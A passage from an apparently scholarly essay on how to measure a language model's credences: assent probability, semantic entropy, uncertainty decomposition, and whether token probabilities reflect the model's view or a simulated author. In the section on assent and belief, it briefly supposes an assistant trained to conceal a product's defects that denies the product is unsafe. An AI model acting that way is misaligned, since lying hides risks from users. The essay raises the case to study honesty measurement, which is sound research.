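This number is still too low, because some probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". An assistant may also decline to answer. The normalised principle ignores these replies and takes the affirmative share of what remains:

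$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} p(t \mid s_X)}.$$

Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed Fight Club, and it gives these probabilities to the possible replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other forms of assent | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 0.10 |

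The simple rule gives a credence of 0.50. The additive rule gives 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. The normalised rule gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. So the same distribution yields credences ranging from an even chance to fairly strong confidence, depending on the rule.

The assent probability of Hofweber and colleagues is a version of the normalised rule, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Their question is "Is it the case that $p$?", and they count all the ways to assent, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more". If $as(p)$ is the total probability of assent and $ds(p)$ that of dissent, the credence is

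$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

In the example, this is again 0.80. Nobody can list every phrase that expresses assent, so they also suggest an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. They considered instructing the model to reply with one of these words, which would remove most other replies. But the instruction changes the text the model is continuing, and they wanted a definition that works for any model without such changes.

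Their formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. If we asked the same model whether Fincher did *not* direct the film, the formula might give 0.30, and the two credences would add up to 1.10. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality and keep the definition. That seems right, since people also have credences that don't add up, and we couldn't test for coherence if the definition guaranteed it.

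### Should "probably" count?

The formula leaves out the 0.15 that went to "Probably". Keeling and Street think that such answers defeat the normalised principle. The principle counts "Yes" and "No" because of what they mean, and leaves out "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the question. But "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" do express an attitude, so by the same reasoning it should count them too. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", we would then have to combine the probability of each answer with the degree of confidence that the answer expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to turn the two into a single number.

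Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude these answers. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that $p$" as "$p$, and I am quite sure of it". The first half is assent, and the second is a comment on the model's own state. A rational speaker says "I am certain" only when their credence is high, and researchers may want to know whether a model follows this norm. To find out, they need a measure of credence that doesn't depend on the phrases they are checking.

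This is a good reason to keep the hedged answers out of that test, but it doesn't show that they carry no information about credence. Also, splitting the sentence into an assertion and a comment on it works for "I am quite sure" but not for "probably", because someone who answers "probably" has avoided asserting the claim.

Leaving out the hedges can also give absurd results. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "Probably not", 0.04 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No". The formula gives 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80, the same credence as before, even though this model usually answers "Probably not". It is more natural to think that the model's credence is low, though a defender of the formula could insist that the model believes the claim fairly strongly and that its hedges don't reflect this.

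Keeling and Street's objection therefore succeeds against the normalised rule as a definition of credence. It does less damage to the rule as an estimate. We could combine the two scales with a weighted average, in which $r_t$ is the confidence that answer $t$ expresses, from 0 for "No" to 1 for "Yes", and the sums run over all answers that express some attitude:

$$cr(p) = \frac{\sum_t r_t \, p(t)}{\sum_t p(t)}.$$

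If "Probably" expresses a confidence between 0.5 and 1, the credence in the original example lies between 0.75 and 0.83, so ignoring the word changed the result by at most 0.05. The choice of weights is a matter of judgment, and a model that always answers "Probably" may be in a different state from one that answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise. But the choice hardly matters when hedged answers have little probability. Researchers who use the formula should report how much probability it left out. The result also depends on how the question is worded, since two questions with the same meaning can get different probabilities.

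### When assent and belief come apart

Suppose that a model only ever answers "yes" or "no". The formula still assumes that it says "yes" in proportion to how strongly it believes the claim, and Wagner and Abend give a reason to doubt this. Someone who is 70% sure that a biased coin fell heads, and who wants to guess correctly, should always guess heads. They will then be right 70% of the time. If they instead guess heads on 70% of occasions, they can expect to be right only

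$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of the time. In the same way, a model that gave the answer most likely to be correct would say "yes" with a probability near 1 to every claim in which its credence was above one half. Researchers often find that a model's token probabilities are higher than its accuracy, and they call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend think it is a mistake to expect the two to match.

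Hofweber and colleagues find it natural to suppose that the more strongly a model believes a claim, the more likely it is to answer "yes". At most, this supports using the formula to rank a model's beliefs by strength. It doesn't show that a result of 0.80 reflects a credence of 0.80 rather than 0.65. To justify the exact number, we would need evidence about how training connected the model's beliefs to its answers.

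The formula also fails for a model that lies. An assistant that has learned to conceal a product's defects will almost always answer "no" when asked whether the product is unsafe, so the formula gives it a credence near 0 that the product is unsafe. Yet it may avoid the product when choosing one for itself. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say their account covers only revealed belief, meaning belief as shown in a model's answers to questions. They take a lie to be an assertion that goes against what the speaker believes, so identifying one would require making sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces. They leave open whether anyone can do that.

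This is a serious limitation for research on honesty, because if assent defines belief, a model that reliably answers "yes" believes what it affirms, whatever goes on inside it.

Getting a number from the formula also doesn't show that a model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pretrained model generally has none, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas an internal state of a pretrained model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. They think training for truthfulness can change this. The formula works equally well on both kinds of model, so even on their account, we need other grounds for thinking that a model has beliefs before we can treat the result as a credence.

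### Pooling open-ended answers by meaning

A yes-or-no question requires the researcher to choose a proposition in advance. For open questions such as "What is the capital of France?", Kuhn and colleagues developed a method called semantic entropy, which groups a model's own answers by meaning. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities $p_i$ spreads out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that entropy calculated over strings mixes uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

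Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference with three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.9 (with "It's Paris") |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.9 (with "Paris") |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The model seems quite uncertain, with an entropy of 0.94 over strings. Counting the two ways of saying "Paris" as one answer lowers the entropy to 0.33.

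The method starts by sampling a set of answers from the model, and fewer than 20 are often enough. It then sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that each follows from the other. A smaller language model makes this judgment, and it sees the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if it passes the test with a member of that cluster, and otherwise starts a new one. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the strings $s$ in each cluster $c$, given the question $x$, and calculates the entropy over clusters:

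$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x).$$

On two sets of questions, semantic entropy predicted whether a model's answers were correct better than ordinary entropy did, and better than asking the model whether its own answer was true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the approach to confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Models also make false statements that aren't arbitrary, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant from Farquhar and colleagues that replaces each cluster's total probability with its share of the sampled answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Researchers elsewhere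 report this share as sampling agreement.

Semantic entropy describes a whole distribution and doesn't indicate which answer the model favors, so it isn't a credence. A model with 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London has the same entropy as one with the numbers swapped. The probability of a single cluster, such as the first model's 0.9 for Paris, is a better candidate. Calculating it means applying the additive principle to open questions.

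The result depends on how the method groups answers by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the automatic judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on the other. Longer answers are harder to sort. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example of two correct descriptions of what happens when ice is heated that present the information in a different order. The test wrongly treats them as different in meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters with a human rater's. Two versions of the entailment test and a method based on embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match.

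*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) represents each whole answer as a vector, clusters the answers by the distance between their vectors, and then adds up string probabilities as before. This avoids the strict test of two-way entailment, but someone still has to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same. Wagner and Abend ask what a method should do with "probably heads", which is close to "heads" but doesn't mean the same thing, so the dispute over "probably" also arises for open questions.

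Two-way entailment is also the wrong relation for calculating a credence. Suppose we ask when someone was born, and the model gives 0.6 to "in 1958" and 0.3 to "on March 22, 1958". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers form separate clusters. The cluster for "in 1958" has a probability of 0.6, but both answers imply that the person was born in 1958, so a credence in that proposition based on these answers should be at least 0.9. To get it, we would have to choose the proposition first and then add up the probabilities of all the answers that entail it.

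### From phrases to states of the world

All these methods sort the strings and then use the pooled probability without testing it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) adds a step that tests the pooled numbers against the probabilities that the evidence supports. In a medical example, a model reads a patient's record and gives 0.45 to "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation", 0.25 to "routine follow-up", 0.10 to "insufficient information" and 0.05 to other replies. A table fixed in advance, called a semantic map, assigns each phrase to a state of the patient. The first two phrases both mean that the case is urgent, so that state gets 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A different prompt might give the two phrases 0.20 and 0.40, which would leave the total unchanged.

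Dixon then divides each state's total by the share of probability that the listed states cover, here 0.95. With only two states, "yes" and "no", this would be the normalised principle. The result can be less reliable when the covered share is small. If $e$ is the total error from sorting phrases wrongly and measuring their probabilities imprecisely, and the states cover at least a share $m_0$ (with $e < m_0$), the errors in the final probabilities add up to at most $2e/m_0$. For an error of 0.03, this limit is 0.075 when the states cover 0.80, but 0.30 when they cover only 0.20. In the "Probably not" example, "Yes" and "No" covered only 0.05, so a very small error could have changed the result a lot.

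The extra step is calibration. Dixon built artificial cases in which the correct probabilities of three states followed exactly from the evidence. He used 240 of these cases to fit a formula for converting a model's pooled probabilities into the correct ones. On 100 new cases, the converted probabilities were close to the correct ones for both of the small OpenAI models tested.

Before conversion, the probabilities could be badly wrong. In one case from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a companion paper, the model put almost all its probability on a bear market when the evidence favored a bull market. Across the cases, the entropy of the unconverted probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct ones (about −0.001). After conversion, the correlation was 0.742. In this experiment, then, pooling answers by meaning was not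 enough to make the spread of the probabilities reflect how uncertain the evidence left the question.

Wagner and Abend would ask the model to write down a probability instead of using its token probabilities. This removes the problem with guessing, because for a model with a credence of 0.7, "70%" is the accurate answer. They admit that such statements are often poorly calibrated, but think better models can overcome this. Dixon compared the two approaches on 200 records of market commentary, with reference answers that had passed a manual check. The state favored by the phrase probabilities was correct in 88.5% of cases, against 81.5% for the probabilities that the same model wrote down. This is evidence about which number was more useful for one task with one model, but it leaves open which of them, if either, was the model's credence.

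Calibration makes that question harder to answer, because the conversion formula contains information that the model may lack. A detective who knows that a witness always names the wrong one of two suspects can work out who did it from the testimony, but the witness doesn't share the detective's belief. Likewise, if a formula turns near-certainty about a bear market into a moderate probability of a bull market, the result is what we should believe after seeing the model's output. It need not be what the model believes, and Dixon explicitly doesn't claim to have found a model's "true belief".

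## When does a spread of possible answers reflect doubt?

Suppose we ask a language model to name a prime number below 10, and it gives "2", "3", "5" and "7" a probability of 0.25 each. We then ask in which year a minor eighteenth-century painter died, and it gives 0.25 each to 1741, 1742, 1743 and 1744. With logarithms to base 2, which measure entropy in bits, both distributions have an entropy of

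$$-4 \times 0.25 \log_2 0.25 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose a model spreads its probability over four primes when asked to name a prime, and does the same over four years when asked when a painter died. All four primes are correct answers, so the model need not have any doubt about them. But at most one of the years is right, so the same spread suggests that the model doesn't know when the painter died. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread over answers with different meanings, can't separate the two cases, because the four primes differ in meaning just as the four years do.

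### Where the spread comes from

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety or randomness in what the model is predicting, and would remain however much the model learned. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several continuations lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, however much the model knows.

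Some cases don't fit this division well. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that a user can clear up an ambiguous question, so that uncertainty is reducible even though it isn't a gap in the model's knowledge. It is more useful to list the sources of spread separately:

| Source of spread | Example | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | "When did this painter die?" | Learning the date |
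| Several correct answers | "Name a prime below 10" | Asking for the largest one |
| An ambiguous question | "Who is the president of this country?" | Saying which country, and when |
| A random process | "How did this fair coin land?" | Looking at the coin |
| Free choice of wording | "Paris" or "It's Paris" | Grouping answers by meaning |

Nobody can identify the source from the model's distribution over answers alone. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this by comparing the model's distribution $p$ with the correct distribution $p^*$. They define epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the two:

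$$KL(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log_2 \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If the correct distribution over the primes is even, the gap is 0. If the painter died in 1742, the correct distribution puts all the probability on that year, and the gap is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. Any formula that uses only $p$ gives the same result in both cases, so we need more information to tell them apart.

### Splitting entropy with several models

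The standard method gets this information by comparing several models. Let $Y$ be the answer, $X$ the question and $\theta$ the parameters of one model in the set, and let $q(Y \mid X)$ be the average of all the models' predictions. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, give the decomposition as

$$\underbrace{H\big(q(Y \mid X)\big)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big(q(Y \mid X, \theta)\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid X)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

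The total entropy is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the individual models' entropies, and researchers take it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information measures how much the models disagree, or equivalently how much we would learn about the answer by finding out which model gave it. It is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

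Suppose we train four models separately. If each gives 0.25 to each of the same four primes, the expected entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. If each gives probability 1 to a different year for the painter's death, the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits. The method then correctly attributes only the spread of years to doubt.

But the method works only if ignorance makes the models disagree. Four models that each gave 0.25 to every year would be just as ignorant, but their mutual information would be 0, so the method would not distinguish the painter question from the primes question. The opposite error is also possible. Tomov and colleagues note that if each model always gives a different correct answer, the mutual information is as high as it can be, even though the average prediction may be perfect.

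A single language model has only one set of parameters, so there is nothing to average over. Bayesian neural networks learn a distribution over parameters, but they require a different kind of training, and training several large models is very expensive. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that nobody has a practical way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. As a substitute, Hou and colleagues gave ChatGPT five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as if they came from five models. The average expected entropy was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so it didn't distinguish them.

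Another option is to compare models that already exist. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, in the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, disagreement between models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. This is useful for catching confident errors, but it isn't evidence that the model itself is in doubt, since two models, like two people, can disagree while both are certain.

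### Iterative prompting

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs only one model. It checks whether showing the model one answer changes the probability it gives to others. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a related proposal, explains the reasoning most clearly by comparing a model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

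Consider a coin that a model knows to be fair. Seeing one toss land heads should leave its probability of heads on the next toss at 0.5. Now suppose the model knows only that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and finds the two equally likely. Its probability of heads is again 0.5, but after seeing one toss land heads, it should be

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The size of the change shows how much the model has left to learn about the coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for a model calibrated at predicting pairs of independent answers to the same question. They train models on such pairs, but ordinary language models don't receive this training.

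Iterative prompting applies the idea to ordinary models anyway. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the steps. The researcher samples several answers and records their probabilities, then adds each answer to the prompt in turn and records how probable every answer has become. Tomov and colleagues do this with a sentence of the form "A possible answer to the question is...", followed by the question again. The next step groups answers with the same meaning and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $\mu(i)$ is the probability of answer $i$ at first, and $\mu(t \mid i)$ is the probability of answer $t$ after the model has seen $i$, the final score is

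$$I = \sum_{i,t} \mu(i)\,\mu(t \mid i)\, \log_2 \frac{\mu(t \mid i)}{\sum_j \mu(j)\,\mu(t \mid j)}.$$

The score is the mutual information between a first answer and a second one. If the model still gives each prime 0.25 after seeing "3", the score is 0. If, after seeing any of the four years, the model gives that year 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the score is about 1.15 bits, which correctly indicates doubt.

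But a model may change its answer for other reasons. If we mention 3 as a possible answer and ask for a prime again, a cooperative assistant might avoid repeating 3 and divide its probability equally among 2, 5 and 7. The score would be about 0.42 bits, even though the model can identify all four primes. A model that tends to copy what it reads would also seem ignorant, and one that ignores suggestions would seem knowledgeable. Tomov and colleagues object that the method depends on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading information in a prompt.

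Sharma and David adapted the method to programming problems. They tested it with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On easy problems, the score had a correlation of −0.22 with the share of tests that the code passed. A version of semantic entropy had a stronger correlation, −0.56. Sharma and David suggest that the problems were too clear for the extra step to help, since it is meant for questions with more than one good answer.

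### Clarification ensembles

Hou and colleagues vary the question instead of the model. Given "Who is the president of this country?", a language model first writes several clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The model under study then answers the question with each clarification $C$ added. Averaging over the clarifications gives a decomposition of the same form:

$$H\big(q(Y \mid X)\big) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\, H\big(q(Y \mid X, C)\big).$$

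The two terms have swapped roles. The mutual information now measures ambiguity, because it is high when different readings lead to different answers. The expected entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. If a question has two equally likely readings and the model is certain of a different name under each, the total entropy is 1 bit, all from ambiguity. If the model instead splits its probability equally between two names under each reading, with no name in common, the total is 2 bits, and 1 of them remains after clarification.

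In one experiment, they used the ambiguity term to pick out the ambiguous questions among 200 from a dataset called AmbigQA. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, and they sampled 10 answers each time. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, their method scored 71.7 and semantic entropy scored 54.9. When they replaced the generated clarifications with ones from the dataset, the score rose to 89.8, so a large part of the difficulty was finding the right readings. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) supports the basic idea, reporting that clarification greatly reduced uncertainty on questions that a second model had labeled ambiguous but had little effect on those it had labeled as cases of missing knowledge.

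However, Hou and colleagues treat the remaining entropy as doubt, which requires assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name a prime below 10" is already clear, so clarifying it changes nothing, and their method would count all 2 bits of entropy as a lack of knowledge.

### Tests on questions with several answers

Tomov and colleagues tested iterative prompting on questions that have several correct answers even when the wording is clear. To get a reference distribution for each question, they counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the reference probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. They then checked how often each method gave the higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions had the larger gap between the model's distribution and the reference. Guessing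 would score 0.5. These are the results for three pretrained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Questions with one answer | 468 questions (MAQA*) | 2,553 questions (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.61–0.67 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers, but it did no better on them than semantic entropy. The problem was worse with larger models. On the first set of multiple-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.69 with a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.52 with a 27-billion-parameter version. Small models often knew none of the correct answers and spread their probability over arbitrary ones, so a wide spread indicated ignorance. In larger models, the spread more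 often reflected the existence of several correct answers.

These results are strong evidence against using the methods to detect a gap between a model's answers and Wikipedia's frequencies, but that gap isn't the same as doubt. A model that always answers "Elsa" has a large gap because it never mentions Anna, but it may still be certain, and correct, that both are princesses in *Frozen*.

Goloburda and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single answer, one asked for any of several answers (such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one left out information needed to answer it. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, but did not test iterative prompting or clarification ensembles. A measure scored 1 if it ranked answers perfectly by quality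 and 0 if it did no better than chance. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several answers. Stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262, although it fell less in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested. So the spread of answers still carried some information about errors when several answers were valid, but less than when only one was.

Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked what the user meant and usually picked one reading and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. A narrow spread therefore doesn't show that a question was clear. Clarification ensembles may have an advantage here, because they produce the other readings even when the model would have ignored them.

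Knowing in advance which questions are ambiguous also helps predict errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. Adding ambiguity labels, whether from people or a classifier, improved some measures by more than 10 points on the same score, scaled to 100.

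### Credence requires rival answers

The probabilities of a set of answers can be credences in those answers only if exactly one answer is right. "2 is a prime below 10" and "7 is a prime below 10" are both true, and a model with accurate credences about primes should have a credence near 1 in each. Its credences for the four primes below 10 would add up to nearly 4. The 0.25 for "7" is only the probability that the model will give 7 as its example. Only one of the four death dates can be right, so 0.25 could be the model's credence in each.

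We can often check whether a spread of answers reflects doubt by asking the model about each answer separately. A model that knows the primes should answer "yes" to all four, whereas its assent probabilities for the four years should add up to no more than 1. This check doesn't require a set of models, but it has the same problems as assent probability, such as how to count "probably". We could also reword the question so that only one answer is right, for instance by asking for the largest prime below 10. If the question is ambiguous, we have to specify its meaning first, because the presidents of two countries are answers to different questions.

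Rivalry is a different requirement from epistemic uncertainty. Heads and tails are rivals because only one can be right, so a model that knows a coin is fair can have a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, even though all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. A model that doesn't know which way the coin is biased can have the same credence. Mutual information differs between these two models, so at best it measures how easily new evidence would change a credence. If we instead ask a model to make up the result of a coin toss, an even split between "heads" and "tails" is not a credence in anything, because there is no coin and no right answer.

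## Does a next-token distribution express the model's own view or predict what some author would write?

A language model may give a wrong answer a high probability because the apparent author of the text would be likely to write it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text written by experts, novelists, liars and people who are mistaken. If the model does this by inferring who might have written the text, then its next-token distribution predicts other people's words and may not reflect any view the model holds.

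### Averaging over possible authors

We can write this account of pretrained models as a formula. If $a$ stands for a possible author, then

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{text} \mid a, \text{context}).$$

Suppose an unfinished web page asks whether people use only 10% of their brains, which is a myth. Judging by the page so far, the model gives a weight of 0.3 to a writer who would answer "yes" with probability 0.9, and a weight of 0.7 to a writer who would do so with probability 0.1. Its probability for "yes" is then

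$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

The 0.34 combines predictions for two possible writers, one who mostly repeats the myth and one who mostly doesn't, so it isn't anyone's credence in the myth. Even a network that had stored the fact that the myth is false would have to output 0.34 to predict the page well.

The number can also change for reasons unrelated to brains. Suppose the page goes on to state that the moon landing was faked before it returns to the question. The first writer would do this with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.01. The weight on the first writer rises to

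$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 0.90,$$

and the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.82. That is a sensible prediction about the page, but a false claim about the moon is no evidence about brains.

Lewis's example of a coin with an unknown bias used the same kind of weighted average. The result, 0.62, was a real credence in heads because the weights were credences in rival hypotheses about the coin. The weights on the two writers concern who is writing, so 0.34 is at most a credence about what will appear on the page.

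In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model can infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these inferences shape what it writes. But Andreas sees no reason to expect a network trained on text by people who disagree to encode a belief of its own about any proposition, and attributes beliefs only to the individual authors the network models in a particular text.

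Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar view of chatbots. They call the network and its sampling software a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. The simulator maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues. On their account, the simulator has no beliefs, although a character can appear to have them.

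### Evidence that models infer an author

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles that weren't labeled by author. A simple classifier could then identify an author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's hidden state partway through a new article. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the propositions the network generated were ones that type believed.

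This shows that a network can learn about authors without being told about them. It is weaker evidence that such a network has no view of its own, because this artificial world had no facts that made one set of propositions true. In real text, many people who write independently agree on where Paris is because they are all describing the same city.

Andreas also discusses experiments closer to ordinary use, in which a model answered questions that invite common misconceptions. With a standard prompt, it answered about 38% truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away any answers. The model could therefore produce many correct answers that it didn't give by default, so its default probabilities were a poor guide to the information it had.

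Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how quickly such a shift happens. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character, for instance as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then recorded the probability that it would answer the next question in the same character. If $c$ is the character, $c'$ is its absence and $x$ is the set of examples, Bayes' rule gives

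$$\ln \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the starting bias for or against the character, and the second is the evidence from the examples. In the fitted version, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The researchers also shifted the starting bias directly by adding a fixed vector to the hidden states. At vector strengths they had not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

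A close fit doesn't prove that the network applies Bayes' rule, since other learning processes also produce S-shaped curves. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) adds evidence from the hidden states of 12 pretrained models. As statements by one character accumulated in the prompt, these states moved towards the average state for that character and ended at an average of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a complete match. The researchers couldn't check whether the models had updated the weights they give to different characters correctly, because nobody knows what those weights are at the start.

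In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to assistants, proposing that post-training mostly refines the network's model of one character, which they call the Assistant. In one result they cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to write that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The bird names bear on the number of states only as evidence of when the writer lived.

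They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we would to a character in a novel. But they also describe training on the bird names as raising the network's credence that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century, so even on their account the network seems to have credences about who is speaking. The weights the network gives to possible authors are a better candidate for its own credences than its output is, because they respond to evidence and guide what it writes. However, these credences are about authors, and most people who ask about a model's confidence want to know how sure it is about subjects such as brains or capitals.

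The account may also be incomplete, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Few human authors write like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining contradictory beliefs about the Assistant. But if the account can explain even this behavior, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

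### Do a pretrained model's states aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues also deny that pretrained models generally have beliefs, but their argument doesn't depend on how the network predicts text. They grant that its internal states may represent the world, but imagining represents the world too. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant, their belief is defective, whereas nothing is wrong with merely imagining it.

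A state of a pretrained network, by contrast, functions correctly if it helps predict the training text. This is true even if the network builds a detailed model of the world, because a simpler but inaccurate model might fit the text better. If truth is not the standard for any of the network's states, then none of them is a belief, and the network has no degrees of belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution suggests a reply, because a part can have its own function while serving a larger one. Hearts evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but their function is to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't is defective. Similarly, a network might contain states whose function is to represent facts accurately, because this helps it predict encyclopedias and laboratory reports. A state that represents what conspiracy theorists write about the moon has a different function,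 which it performs well when it matches their claims.

The two standards still lead to different verdicts when all the sources share a mistake. A state that reproduces the mistake helps with prediction, and pretraining would not penalize it. Hofweber and colleagues can say this shows that the state was always for predicting text. But a person who learned everything from the same sources would make the same mistake, and we would call it a false belief.

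### Does human feedback reward truth?

Hofweber and colleagues think a network's states can acquire truth as their standard in several ways. Human raters can reward truthful answers, a camera can connect the network to its surroundings, or developers can deliberately select training text because it is true. Training on text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

They themselves raise a difficulty with the first of these, which is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If 70% of raters believe the myth about brains, an answer that affirms it wins approval 70% of the time and a correct answer only 30%, so training for approval favors the myth. Approval and truth mostly coincide on questions that raters can easily check, but they diverge on the difficult questions where a model's opinion would be most useful.

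This shows that feedback can teach a model falsehoods, but it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Children also learn some false beliefs from their parents and teachers. If having beliefs depends on deliberate selection for truth, raters who try to reward truth may provide that selection even when they make mistakes.

But this defense makes the existence of beliefs depend on what the developers intended. Imagine two networks with identical parameters, one trained on text chosen because it was true and the other on the same text chosen for its style. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, only the first might have beliefs, although the two would behave identically and have the same hidden states. Anyone who thinks, as functionalists do, that credences explain behavior has a good reason to reject this standard.

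### An estimate behind the predictions

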